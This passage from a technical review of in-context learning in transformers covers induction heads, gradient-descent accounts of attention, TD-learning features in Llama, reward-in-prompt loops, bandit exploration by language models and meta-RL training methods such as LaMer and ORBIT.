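The best-understood circuit for in-context learning (ICL) in sequence models is the induction head, which continues a pattern that appeared earlier in the text. It consists of two attention heads in successive layers. At each position, an attention head computes a query and compares it with the key at every position up to that point. The better a key matches the query, the more the head copies from that key's position.

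Suppose a text begins "Ilse Brandt called Omar, and then Ilse", and each word is one token. An induction head predicts "Brandt" in three steps:

1. At "Brandt", the first head attends to the previous position and copies "Ilse" from it. The activations at "Brandt" now also record that "Ilse" came just before.
2. At the second "Ilse", the second head's query matches positions whose preceding word was "Ilse", so the head attends to "Brandt".
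3. The second head copies "Brandt" forward, which raises the probability of "Brandt" as the next token.

The circuit needs two layers because "Brandt" and the second "Ilse" have nothing in common until the first head does its copying. It works for names that never appeared in training because the rule depends only on repetition.

The two strategies in Singh and colleagues' coopetition experiments use the same mechanism for the second step. Both attend to a label in the context and copy it to the output. ICL finds the label through the image beside it, while the strategy that replaces ICL finds it through a memorised link between character and label.

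In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) credit Olsson and colleagues (2022) with tracing most of transformers' in-context learning (ICL) to induction heads. Earlier work had found that these heads form at about the time training loss drops sharply and ICL improves. To study how the heads form, Muşat and colleagues trained a simplified two-layer transformer on lists of random items and labels, where the model could find the right label only by copying it from the context.

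If all the weights start at zero, they proved, training can move the network along only 19 directions, however many weights it has. In experiments, just three of these mattered, and they correspond to the three steps of the induction head. The researchers also proved that the steps develop in reverse order:

- **Output.** At first, attention averages everything in the context. That average includes the right label, so training first learns to output whatever the second head retrieves.
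- **Matching.** Each label's average includes a faint trace of the item before it. Once the output works, training can use this trace to improve the second head's matching.
- **Looking back.** With the other two steps in place, attending to the previous position greatly reduces the loss, and the first head learns it quickly.

With $N$ pairs in the context, the output step takes time proportional to $N$ to form and the full circuit takes time proportional to $N^2$, so doubling the number of pairs makes the circuit take about four times as long. Muşat and colleagues suggest that burstiness may help ICL by bringing related items closer together, which would shorten the effective context, but they did not test this.

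### Gradient descent in an attention layer

Copying from the prompt cannot solve a regression problem, because the answer for a new input may be a number that doesn't appear there. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that a single attention layer can solve such problems approximately by doing the same calculation as a step of gradient descent.

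Suppose the prompt contains $N$ examples of a rule $y = wx$ with an unknown number $w$. The usual way to fit $w$ is to reduce the squared error,

$$L(w)=\frac{1}{2N}\sum_i (w x_i-y_i)^2,$$

by repeatedly adjusting $w$ against the slope of $L$. With a step size of $\eta$, each adjustment is

$$\Delta w=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i (y_i-w x_i)\,x_i.$$

Starting from $w=0$, one step gives the following prediction for a new input:

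$$\hat y=\frac{\eta}{N}\sum_i y_i\,x_i\,x_{\text{new}}.$$

The output of linear attention is a plain sum,

$$\sum_i v_i\,(k_i\,q),$$

where $q$ is the query at the new input, and $k_i$ and $v_i$ are the key and the value (the content to be copied) at example $i$. If the weights make $k_i=x_i$, $q=x_{\text{new}}$ and $v_i=\eta y_i/N$, this output equals the prediction after one gradient step. The layer never computes a slope or stores $w$.

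For example, take the two pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), which follow $y=2x$, and a new input of 3. With $\eta=0.3$, the first pair contributes 0.15 × 2 × 1 × 3, or 0.9, and the second contributes 0.15 × 4 × 2 × 3, or 3.6. The prediction is 4.5, as if $w$ were 1.5, while the right answer is 6. The layer can also subtract its prediction for each example from that example's answer, leaving 0.5 and 1. A second layer that repeats the calculation on these remainders adds 1.125, for a prediction of 5.625.

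Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single linear attention layer on random regression problems with ten-number inputs. The learned weights matched the construction, apart from a rescaling that leaves the output unchanged. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer's error grew in the same way as gradient descent's.

Deeper networks, with two or five layers, did better than the same number of plain gradient descent steps. They matched a variant called GD++, which also transforms the inputs at each step to speed up the descent. The match was worse with softmax attention, which real language models use.

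*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) gives a rival account, finding that transformers approach the answer at the faster rate of second-order methods, which use the curvature of the loss as well as its slope.

### From regression to next-token prediction

The 2022 experiments trained networks explicitly to learn from examples. In a follow-up, *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers*, von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues (2023) say that such training "forced" ICL to appear, so they instead trained networks to predict the next item in a sequence. In the simplest case, each item is a list of numbers that a hidden matrix turns into the next item, and each sequence has its own matrix.

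In the trained network, a probe could read the previous item almost perfectly from the output of the first attention layer. That layer had evidently combined neighbouring items into pairs, much like the first step of an induction head. Each pair serves as a regression example, with one item as the input and the next as the target. The researchers report that later layers fit a model to these pairs by a gradient-based method and use it to predict the next item.

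This process has been called a mesa-optimiser. It fits the definition because the trained network reduces an error internally, but that error measures only how well a model fits the current sequence, which is far from a goal about the outside world. The process is emergent only in the sense that the training objective implies it. Each sequence has a new matrix, so a network that ignores the context will predict badly.

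Even very simple networks do not always learn plain gradient descent. A single layer of linear attention trained on sequences of this kind provably learns to take one gradient step if the data meet a certain condition. Otherwise, it generally learns to do something else. Recovering the true distribution of the sequences requires a stronger condition.

### The objection from linear toy models

There are good reasons to doubt that language models learn from prompts by gradient descent, although people sometimes draw that conclusion from these results. A regression prompt contains all the information needed to find the rule, but with factual questions like the ones GPT-3 answered, the examples only show what sort of answer to give, and it is hard to say what error a gradient step would reduce.

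Linearity also makes the match less surprising. The prediction after one gradient step from zero is a sum of products, which is exactly what linear attention computes. The same sum appeared in the previous section as an early piece of what kernel regression learns, and there it estimated the direction of the hidden task. "Gradient descent" is only one of several correct descriptions of this layer. In deeper networks, the match depends on GD++, which has extra settings that the researchers tuned to fit. A description that flexible can fit a network even if the network runs a different algorithm.

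Wu, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, describe the linear regression setting as "far removed from real-world scenarios". They trained transformers on types of classification task designed to have a known best learning method. A transformer trained on one type learned to classify the way the best method for that type does. A transformer trained on a mixture of three types did about as well on each type as the method designed for it.

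The transformer could also solve a type of task missing from training, in which the label depended on a point's distance from the origin. This is evidence that it does more than store three methods and pick one. Wu and colleagues conclude that it constructed its own algorithm to fit its training data. This algorithm may work poorly on other data.

In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues showed experimentally that attention can learn to perform gradient descent. They proposed the link to language models as a hypothesis, and expected their findings to explain only a limited part of a complex process. Experiments on language models are needed to determine whether those models also perform gradient descent.

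### Prediction errors inside Llama

Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) ran one such experiment to look for a different algorithm, temporal difference (TD) learning. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, they had the language model Llama 3 70B play a simple text game. The model first chooses left or right, which leads to one of two states and earns nothing. It then makes a second choice and earns a reward that depends on both choices.

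Llama often found the best pair of choices over 30 rounds, while a version with 8 billion parameters stayed near chance. Of the learning rules that the researchers fitted to Llama's choices, the best was Q-learning. In the theory section's notation, it updates its value $Q(s,a)$ for action $a$ in state $s$ using the TD error,

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a).$$

The error is positive when the outcome is better than expected. It also lets a reward for the second choice raise the value of the first.

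The researchers looked for this signal inside Llama using sparse autoencoders, small networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time. A feature about halfway through the model correlated with the TD error at 0.58. When the researchers switched it off, Llama played significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the feature least related to the TD error did not make Llama play less like a Q-learner.

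Similar features appeared in two other tasks. In one, Llama predicted the moves of a Q-learning agent in a grid. In the other, it predicted the next place in a random walk around a network of 15 places, with no rewards. TD learning can also learn which places tend to follow which, and Llama's features matched the errors of that process (0.60) much better than they matched simple surprise at the next place (0.18). Switching off the best-matching feature reduced Llama's accuracy from 24.3 to 18.9 per cent. Each place has about four neighbours, so the best possible accuracy is about 25 per cent.

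The interventions show that Llama uses these features, which correlation alone could not show, but they are weaker evidence that it uses the TD rule. A correlation of 0.58 accounts for only about a third of the variation, and the researchers picked the best match from many features. A feature that signals an unexpectedly good result would be useful to many kinds of learner, so removing it would harm their performance too. Demircan and colleagues also trained separate autoencoders for each task and did not find the circuit that computes the signal.

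Even so, the result contrasts sharply with the maze study, in which Fang and Rajan trained a transformer specifically to adapt and found no usable values. Llama learned mainly to predict text, yet it has signals that resemble those of a textbook reinforcement learning algorithm. The very different tasks and tests may explain part of the contrast, but it counts against the simple idea that training for adaptation produces textbook reinforcement learning and text prediction does not.

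### Why one circuit forms and not another

The same training objective can also produce different circuits. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) trained two-layer transformers on sequences of ten symbols, in which the probabilities for each symbol depend only on the previous symbol. A table of these probabilities defines a task, and the researchers varied how many tables they used in training.

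With many tables, the network formed a statistical induction head, which finds every earlier occurrence of the current symbol and averages what came next, so it also works on new tables. With few tables, it instead formed a "task recognition head", which encodes each pair of neighbouring symbols and averages the codes over the whole sequence into a "task vector" that identifies which stored table is in use. A later layer combines this vector with the current symbol to make the prediction.

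The researchers tested this account by replacing one sequence's task vector with another's. The network then predicted according to the second sequence's table, even though its input was still the first sequence.

The induction head began to appear when training included about 94 tables. Near that number, some networks formed it and others had not by the end of training, though they differed only in their random starting weights. So even the objective and the task distribution together do not always determine the circuit.

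Gibson and colleagues suspected that whichever circuit starts to predict well first takes over the learning. When they slowed the training of the induction head without changing what the network could represent, the number of tables needed for the head to appear roughly doubled. When they instead sped up memorisation by giving part of the network the identity of the table in use, the number rose about tenfold. Both results fit their hypothesis and would be hard to explain by a lack of capacity.

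Knowing which circuit a network uses is also not enough to tell whether it can handle new tasks. A transformer that was prevented from forming an induction head still learned to predict sequences from new tables when its task vector was large enough. Its averaging circuit then supplied the sequence's own statistics instead of just identifying a stored table.

It is even harder to infer from a circuit why training produced it. Induction heads form in Muşat and colleagues' task, which requires copying from the context, but they also form in language models, whose developers did not set out to produce them. Finding one in a trained network therefore does not show whether the objective required it. Gibson and colleagues could explain why their circuits formed because they changed the training and saw the outcome change. Researchers can rarely do this with a large language model, since each variation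 would require another expensive training run.

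## Tests of language models given rewards but no training to adapt

Several research groups have tested whether a language model can learn from rewards in its prompt when the experimenters have not trained it to do so. Commercial models may already have been rewarded for improving over several attempts, since their makers do not disclose everything they do after pretraining. The tests therefore show what existing models can do, but not that next-token prediction alone produced the ability.

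A model that does better on its tenth attempt than on its first may be copying useful parts of its past attempts, regardless of their scores, or using the rewards to tell good attempts from bad ones. It may also be seeking information by trying something uncertain because the result will help later. All three can raise the score in the same way, so researchers have to vary the attempts, the rewards or the available choices to tell them apart.

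### A prompt that grows with each attempt

Song, Moeini and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Is Enough*, tested a simple loop that they call ICRL prompting:

1. The model receives a task and answers it.
2. A program or a judging model gives the answer a numerical reward.
3. The software running the test adds the answer to the prompt, with the word "Reward" and the number beside it.
4. The model tries the same task again with its earlier answers and rewards in view, as many as the context window can hold.

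Each prompt also contains an instruction. One version is to give an answer completely different from all the earlier ones, and the other is to give an answer that will earn a higher reward. The researchers either alternated the two instructions or let the model choose between them.

One task was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. The same model, with a different prompt, graded each step by whether 24 still seemed reachable. GPT-4.1 solved 90 per cent of the problems at least once with alternating instructions, compared with 49 per cent when it answered independently each time. Two other methods use written feedback. Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer, reached 47 per cent, and Reflexion, in which it writes down lessons from each attempt, reached 44 per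 cent.

The loop also did well on ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation of school science experiments. With it, GPT-4.1 mini's best attempts averaged 88 points out of 100, against 83 with Self-Refine and 74 with Reflexion. In a creative writing task, a judging model chose the loop's stories over Reflexion's 59 per cent of the time and over Self-Refine's 86 per cent.

The gains in competition mathematics were less consistent. On problems from the Harvard–MIT tournament, Qwen3-32B solved 33 per cent with the loop, 23 per cent with Reflexion and 17 per cent with Self-Refine. When the same model reasoned at length before answering, the loop and Reflexion tied at 60 per cent. In that mode, the model solved 80 per cent of problems from another contest with the loop and 83 per cent with Self-Refine.

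Some of the gain in the Game of 24 probably comes from variety. A problem counts as solved if any of the 50 answers is right, which favours a method that prompts the model for different answers. But variety doesn't explain the whole gain, because the model did significantly worse when Song and colleagues told it to explore without giving it rewards. Scores also fell when they set every reward to zero or kept only the last three attempts in the prompt.

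The test with zeros is hard to interpret because it gives the model false information rather than no information. On the scale used for this game, zero means that 24 is out of reach, so a row of zeros marks even correct steps as dead ends.

A better test of whether a model uses its rewards involved 30 scientific papers published after GPT-4.1 mini's training data ended. The model saw only a paper's title and had to write its abstract. Its reward was the share of the real abstract's wording that it reproduced. After 200 rounds the loop reached 0.59, while Reflexion reached 0.46 and the best of 1,024 independent answers reached 0.44. The model had no other source of information about the hidden text, so it probably used the rewards. Longer abstracts tend to score higher on this measure, but learning to write longer abstracts because they score higher would also be a use of reward.

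Song and colleagues also measured attention in Qwen3-32B as it processed past stories with randomly assigned rewards of 1 or 10. In 29 per cent of the 2,048 attention heads they examined, attention to a story varied with its reward, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance. They did not test whether these heads affect the model's next answer.

### Changing the rewards but not the attempts

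If reward drives the improvement, false rewards should stop it. In *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?*, Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) ran a similar loop with true rewards, flipped rewards that made the best attempts look like the worst, random rewards, and no rewards. The tasks came from ScienceWorld and from two sets of programming problems, HumanEval+ and MBPP+, where the reward is the share of tests that a program passes.

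Qwen-3.5-9B, a small open model, did better in all four versions than when it answered without any memory. True, random and missing rewards gave nearly the same improvement, and flipped rewards were only slightly worse on the programming tasks. The rewards may still have had a modest effect. On HumanEval+, the estimated benefit of true rewards over none was 3.7 percentage points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −5.6 to 13.

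Kwon and colleagues see improvement that persists when rewards are random as ordinary in-context learning rather than in-context reinforcement learning. They compare it with a 2022 finding by Sewon Min and colleagues that worked examples can help a model even when their labels are random.

The past attempts seem to help partly by supplying useful material. On MBPP+, the researchers mixed the lines of past programs with lines from another program. Most of the resulting programs no longer ran, but they helped about as much as intact ones. Using attempts at a different problem instead halved the score. On ScienceWorld, shuffling the order of past actions did no harm.

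To measure copying directly, Kwon and colleagues compared the probability Qwen-3.5-9B assigned to one of its past programs with and without that program in the prompt. Including the lowest-scoring program raised its log-probability by 0.416 per token. Adding rewards to the prompt changed this figure by at most 0.058, about 14 per cent of the effect of including the program.

That figure compares programs shown with a reward to programs shown without one. Changing a low reward to a high one has a larger effect. The worst program gained 0.360 with its true, low reward and 0.474 with a flipped reward that marked it as the best. The difference is about 27 per cent of the effect of showing the program.

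The model's answers show the same weak preference. It copied its best past program exactly in 3.0 per cent of new answers when the reward was true, and in 1.6 per cent when the reward marked that program as the worst. Moving the program to the end of the prompt raised the rate above 13 per cent. Telling the model to try something different hardly reduced copying.

### Why the count of 14 is misleading

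Kwon and colleagues then tested six models on 30 problems from each programming set, giving 360 model-problem pairs. Each prompt contained the same five past attempts, and only the rewards varied. In 213 pairs, the attempts with true rewards did not help. In 133, they helped, but random or flipped rewards worked at least as well. The remaining 14 were "reward-sensitive", meaning that true rewards gave a better score than either random or flipped ones.

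These definitions count every tie as evidence that the model does not use rewards. If a model solves a problem every time, no matter which rewards it sees, true rewards cannot improve its results, so the pair counts as "reward-agnostic". Kwon and colleagues do not report how many pairs tied, but their totals suggest that many did.

Suppose that rewards made no difference and that there were no ties. Each of the three kinds of reward would then come out on top about a third of the time, so true rewards would win in about 49 of the 147 pairs that improved. They won in 14. Unless true rewards do harm, which the first experiment gives no sign of, ties must account for much of the agnostic class. Each score is an average over 15 answers, so ties are most likely where all the answers are perfect. The three strongest models, which should reach perfect scores most often, also supply most of the agnostic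 pairs:

| Models | No improvement | Reward-agnostic | Reward-sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 72 | 100 | 8 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B, Qwen-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B | 141 | 33 | 6 |

We can therefore learn little from the 14 pairs about how often reward matters when it could make a difference. It would be more useful to know how often true rewards won among the pairs whose scores differed.

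The first experiment is better evidence for a small effect, because Qwen-3.5-9B had plenty of room to improve. In a related test on MBPP+, it averaged only about 0.25 out of 1. But when Kwon and colleagues sorted the problems in the first experiment by the same definitions, about half of the improvement on MBPP+ was reward-sensitive. Reward may matter more when the model can build on its earlier attempts than when it sees five fixed attempts.

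### How both results can be right

Song and colleagues show that a model can improve a great deal when its prompt includes rewards, and Kwon and colleagues show that such improvement does not always depend on the rewards. These findings are compatible, because there are good reasons to expect rewards to matter more in some tasks than in others.

A model that can recognise bugs can judge a program by reading it. It learns little from being told that the program passed 40 per cent of its tests, and that number does not identify the faulty line. In the Game of 24, each step had its own reward, so the model could see where an attempt went wrong. In the abstract task, the model could not tell from its own text which words matched the hidden original.

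The two studies also used different models. Song and colleagues tested GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and several open models, most of them larger than the open models Kwon and colleagues tested. Kwon and colleagues tested six models, none of which they knew to have more than 100 billion parameters. But weaker models cannot fully explain the different results, because the six included GPT-5-mini, which uses rewards very well in a simpler setting.

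In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?*, Harris and Slivkins (2025) gave models a complete record of payouts from five buttons and asked them only to name the button with the highest average so far. When they later extended the paper to GPT-5 models, GPT-5-mini was right every time. Its low count of reward-sensitive programming problems is therefore more likely due to the problems, or the ties, than to an inability to use numbers.

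Instructions may also matter. Song and colleagues told their models to aim for higher rewards. Kwon and colleagues mentioned the past scores in their programming prompt but asked only for code. In their ScienceWorld prompt, they asked the model to imitate high-scoring attempts but to reply with a single action "and no explanation".

When Qwen-3.5-9B wrote a short thought before its program, it reproduced its best past attempt in 5.7 per cent of answers and its worst in 1.3 per cent. Without the thought, the rates were 3.0 and 2.5 per cent. Reasoning evidently helped it favour the better program, but it may have judged the code itself instead of using the reward. The researchers did not rule this out by repeating the test with flipped rewards. On ScienceWorld, flipping the rewards hurt performance more when they were given as words such as "failure" and "partial success" instead of numbers.

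The most direct test would be to flip the rewards in the abstract task. If the loop still reached 0.59, reward could not be the cause.

### Early commitment in bandit problems

Bandit problems make copying less useful, because a model can't infer a button's payout from a past choice without seeing the reward that followed. They also test whether a model will seek information, which training on prediction gives no direct reason to expect, as the theory section explained.

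*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on such problems. In the main problem, the best of five buttons gave a reward 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 40 per cent. In more than 60 per cent of runs with a basic prompt, GPT-4 never chose the best button again after some early point.

Only GPT-4 explored well, and only with a prompt that hinted at exploring, asked for step-by-step reasoning and replaced the list of past rounds with each button's average payout. The same prompt failed without the averages, so part of the problem was arithmetic. Harris and Slivkins later confirmed that GPT-4 often could not tell from a raw record which button had the highest average payout. GPT-5-mini has overcome that problem, but it got its perfect score on a test that gave it the record, so it did not have to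 gather the record itself.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested whether Google's Gemma 2 models copy frequent choices or use rewards. They gave the models a record of random choices, with up to 100 extra choices of one button. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, chose the most frequent button 96 per cent of the time, regardless of the reward that button had given. The largest, with 27 billion, did so only 14 per cent of the time and mostly chose the button with the highest reward in the record.

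The larger model used reward, but it soon stopped looking for better options. With ten buttons and 50 rounds, it tried 6.5 of them on average and almost no new ones after the tenth round. With 20 buttons, it left more than half untried. The models also often failed to act on a good strategy when they knew one. In a further test, 87 per cent of their written reasoning was correct, but even when it was, 64 per cent of the choices went to the button that looked best so far. Schmied and colleagues improved exploration by fine-tuning, which the next section covers.

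Rewording the prompt can also help. Sasso, Conserva and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration with Foundation Models*, asked older GPT and Gemini models to earn the most reward either "by pulling" the best lever or "by finding out" which lever was best. The second wording led to better exploration, and with it GPT-4 performed nearly as well as standard bandit algorithms when the levers' payouts differed widely.

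In *DORA Explorer*, Gurjar, Ishmam and Marino (2026) changed how the software around a language model picks an action, without changing the model or its training. When Llama 3.1 8B was set to give its most probable answer, it chose the best lever in 10 per cent of 500 rounds. The new software asks the model for several candidate actions and picks among them, almost at random at first and later mostly by how confident the model is in each. This raised the share to 70 per cent, close to the 74 per cent of Thompson sampling. The improvement shows that the model's preferences contained useful information about the levers, but the early exploration came from a schedule that Gurjar and colleagues had written.

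### The pull of option names

Most bandit tests give the options neutral names such as colours. *Semantic Bandits* (Austin, Suleman and Cheung, 2026) used names that suggest the size of each option's reward. In one version, three options called "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest" gave an average of 75, 50 and 25 points respectively. The researchers then swapped the first and last names, so that "Highest" gave the fewest points on average.

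The table gives the results for a clothes-recommendation task in which each option's reward never changed. The score is the reward lost as a share of the most a player could lose. It is 0 for always choosing the best option, 1 for always choosing the worst, and 0.5 on average for choosing at random.

| Model | Random strings as names | Helpful rank names | Misleading rank names |
|---|---|---|---|
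| Qwen3-32B | 0.16 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 0.47 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.22 |

The standard algorithm UCB1, which ignores names, scored 0.15. Qwen matched that score when the names were meaningless strings, so it was able to explore this problem well. With misleading names, Qwen rarely tried the best option, and OLMo chose the worst option every time. Both models would have found the best option by trying each option once.

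This failure comes more from not seeking information than from not using it. A model that predicts the option called "Lowest" will give the smallest reward tends not to choose it, so it doesn't receive the reward that would correct the prediction. When the names are helpful, the same reliance on names lets Qwen and OLMo beat UCB1 easily. A test with realistic, helpful names can therefore make a model look good at learning from reward when it is mostly relying on what the words mean.

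The rank names had little effect on Gemini, but other names could mislead it. When the researchers swapped names whose value Gemini could infer from general knowledge, its score on the clothing task rose to 0.56. The exact figures are uncertain because each condition had only ten runs.

The models explored much more when all the payouts were negative, even though the options kept the same ranking. Qwen and OLMo became far more likely to switch once the first reward fell below zero. They seem to treat any positive number as good enough, which is a poor rule when the scale is unknown. A warning that names might mislead increased exploration slightly. Adding an instruction to explore increased it much more, but made results somewhat worse when the names were helpful.

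### Gathering evidence and drawing conclusions from it

Longer reasoning helps language models use evidence more than it helps them gather it. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Comparing Exploration—Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans*, looked for directed exploration, which means choosing an option because its value is uncertain. In a game with two levers and fixed average payouts, models that reasoned before answering explored this way about as much as people did. In a game with four levers whose payouts drifted over 300 rounds, they explored less effectively than people, though their total losses were sometimes similar. The drifting game is harder because a lever that paid badly 50 rounds ago may now be the best, and the player can only find out by pulling it again.

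A bandit score still combines the two skills. Guiomar, Torre and colleagues (2026) separated them in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, using a game in which gathering evidence earns no reward. One of four buttons shows red 90 per cent of the time and the others 50 per cent. The player presses buttons for 2 to 15 rounds, then has to identify the one that usually shows red. Some buttons are blocked in each round. An ideal player succeeds in 67.8 per cent of games. People averaged about 61 per cent, and GPT-5 mini, among the best of the models, did about as well.

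Guiomar and colleagues measured how well each player gathered evidence by calculating how often an ideal reasoner would have named the right button from that player's presses. The gap between this rate and 67.8 per cent is the loss from poor sampling, and the gap between this rate and the player's actual success rate is the loss from poor inference. Across eight models, extended reasoning cut the inference loss by 10.9 percentage points but the sampling loss by only 3.0. With extended reasoning, several models drew conclusions at least as well as people did, but every model still chose its evidence less well.

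The best strategy in this game is to keep pressing whichever available button is currently most likely to be the odd one, because a run of reds or an early green confirms or rejects it fastest. Pressing the same button repeatedly is therefore not a sign of poor sampling. People followed this strategy more closely than the models did, especially when the most likely button was blocked and they had to choose the next most likely.

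## Language models trained across repeated attempts

Meta-RL should make language models less prone to settle early on whichever option looks good. In December 2025, Jiang and colleagues tested this by training copies of a language model either on whole trials, a method they call LaMer, or on single episodes.

### How LaMer works

The main comparison uses Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters, on three tasks. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets and must avoid trapping them against a wall. MineSweeper hides three mines in a grid of 36 cells. In Webshop, a simulated online shop, the model has to find and buy a product that fits a description. A trial has at most three episodes:

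1. The model plays an episode. If it succeeds, the trial ends.
2. If it fails, a prompt asks it to write a reflection on what went wrong and a plan for the next attempt.
3. The task restarts from the same position, with the earlier attempts and reflections now in the prompt.

Training credits each action with the reward that follows it in its own episode, plus a discounted share of the reward from later episodes. For step $t$ of episode $n$ in a trial of $N$ episodes, this return is

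$$G_t^{(n)} = g_t^{(n)} + \sum_{m=n+1}^{N-1} \gamma_{\text{traj}}^{\,m-n}\, g_0^{(m)},$$

where $g_t^{(n)}$ is the discounted reward from step $t$ to the end of episode $n$, and $g_0^{(m)}$ is the same quantity for the whole of a later episode $m$.

LaMer gives 10 points for a success and, by default, discounts rewards by a factor of 0.6 between episodes. Ignoring the discount within episodes, the actions in a failed first attempt receive 6 points if the second attempt succeeds and 3.6 if only the third does. Ordinary reinforcement learning would give those actions nothing. LaMer also rewards each reflection according to the result of the next attempt, which trains the model to write useful reflections.

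The baseline uses GiGPO, the same reinforcement learning algorithm as LaMer, but trains on single episodes. For each task in an update, LaMer played 8 trials of three episodes and the baseline played 24 independent episodes, so both played the same number. Episodes within a trial have to run one after another, and LaMer took about twice as long to train.

### First attempts and later ones

The table shows the percentage of tasks each method solved within one attempt and within three. Reflexion uses only prompting.

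| Method | Sokoban, 1 | Sokoban, 3 | MineSweeper, 1 | MineSweeper, 3 | Webshop, 1 | Webshop, 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflexion | 6.4 | 12.1 | 5.5 | 9.8 | 2.7 | 3.5 |
| Ordinary RL (GiGPO) | 41.6 | 44.1 | 52.0 | 55.1 | 73.4 | 75.2 |
| Meta-RL (LaMer) | 42.4 | 55.9 | 44.1 | 74.4 | 67.8 | 89.1 |

After three attempts, LaMer leads ordinary RL by about 12 points on Sokoban, 19 on MineSweeper and 14 on Webshop. (The paper's abstract swaps the MineSweeper and Webshop figures.) This lead comes almost entirely from the later attempts. LaMer's first attempts were better by only a fraction of a point on Sokoban, and were worse by 8 points on MineSweeper and 6 on Webshop.

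The difference is clearest on the tasks that each model failed at first. LaMer went on to solve 23 per cent of these in Sokoban, 54 per cent in MineSweeper and 66 per cent in Webshop. Ordinary RL solved between 4 and 7 per cent.

In that comparison, the baseline had no memory of its earlier attempts. When Jiang and colleagues gave it the same kind of memory as LaMer, its score after three attempts rose to 47.9 per cent on Sokoban and 60.4 per cent on MineSweeper, and fell slightly to 74.0 per cent on Webshop. This comparison is fairer, although the baseline had not been trained to use such a memory. LaMer still leads by 8, 14 and 15 points respectively.

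Some of LaMer's gain may come from more varied attempts rather than from learning from earlier ones. Ordinary RL made the model's play more uniform, so its second attempt was more likely to repeat the first. LaMer kept more of the original model's variety, which would raise the chance of at least one success even if the model learned nothing from its failures. Clearing LaMer's memory between attempts at test time would separate the two effects.

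Meta-RL can improve first attempts as well as later ones. When Jiang and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on Sokoban, their meta-RL method, LaMer, led ordinary RL by 11.7 points on the first attempt and by 14.0 after three, so most of its advantage was present before the model had any earlier attempts to learn from. On MineSweeper, LaMer's lead with the same model grew from 8.6 points on the first attempt to 23.4 after three.

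### The discount and the reflections

Jiang and colleagues varied the discount between episodes, which determined whether exploring was worthwhile in the theory section's two-lever example. The best value was 0.6 for Sokoban and Webshop, and 0.9 for MineSweeper. A drawback of higher values is that they give the model less reason to solve the task right away.

They also retrained the model with different contents in its memory. With only the reflections, it did slightly better after three attempts than with both reflections and past actions. With only the past actions, it solved 89.3 per cent of Webshop tasks, 69.5 per cent of MineSweeper boards and 34.8 per cent of Sokoban puzzles.

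The Sokoban figure is well below the 44.1 per cent achieved by ordinary RL, so rewarding whole trials does not guarantee an improvement. Unlike in the other two tasks, the player in Sokoban sees the whole board from the start, so a failed attempt can reveal a flaw in the player's plan but no hidden fact about the puzzle. This may be why writing out the flaw helped so much.

### Harder and unseen tasks

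Jiang and colleagues next tested the trained models with more boxes in Sokoban and more mines in MineSweeper. Both models got worse, but LaMer stayed ahead at every level. On the hardest levels, it led by 10 points in Sokoban and by 5 in MineSweeper, down from 19 at the training difficulty.

The LaMer study trained models on four kinds of household chore in ALFWorld, a text simulation, and held out two to test performance on unseen tasks. LaMer solved 81.0 per cent of tasks that involved cooling an object, against 58.1 for ordinary RL, and 50.2 per cent of those that involved placing two objects, against 36.0. It also led by 22 points on cleaning tasks, which were part of its training, so the results may reflect a general advantage that carries over to similar chores rather than a special ability to learn new ones.

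Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) set a more demanding test in *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL*. They trained Qwen3-8B on five games, including Wordle and Blackjack, and tested it on mazes and on Mastermind, a code-guessing game. Their method, ORBIT, rewards the model for the number of successes in three episodes and does not prompt it to reflect. The table gives the percentage of third attempts that succeeded.

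| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22 | 27 |
| Ordinary RL on the same games | 45 | 21 |
| ORBIT | 55 | 59 |

In Mastermind, ordinary RL made the model slightly worse, while training on whole trials more than doubled its success rate. In the maze, though, most of the extra exploration came from ordinary RL. After failing once, the untrained model visited 1.6 new places on its second attempt, compared with 4.1 for the model trained with ordinary RL and 4.7 for ORBIT. The paper's main text does not state whether the two training methods used the same amount of computing.

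Larger ORBIT models improved most on the third attempt and least on the first. The 14-billion-parameter version sometimes did worse than smaller ones on its first attempt. Lin and colleagues think it may use that attempt to gather information.

### A rerun with a different result

LaMer's advantage may depend on how much the model reasons before it acts. Jiang and colleagues turned off Qwen3-4B's long-reasoning mode. In *MAGE*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) left it on and retrained both LaMer and the GiGPO baseline, again with equal numbers of episodes.

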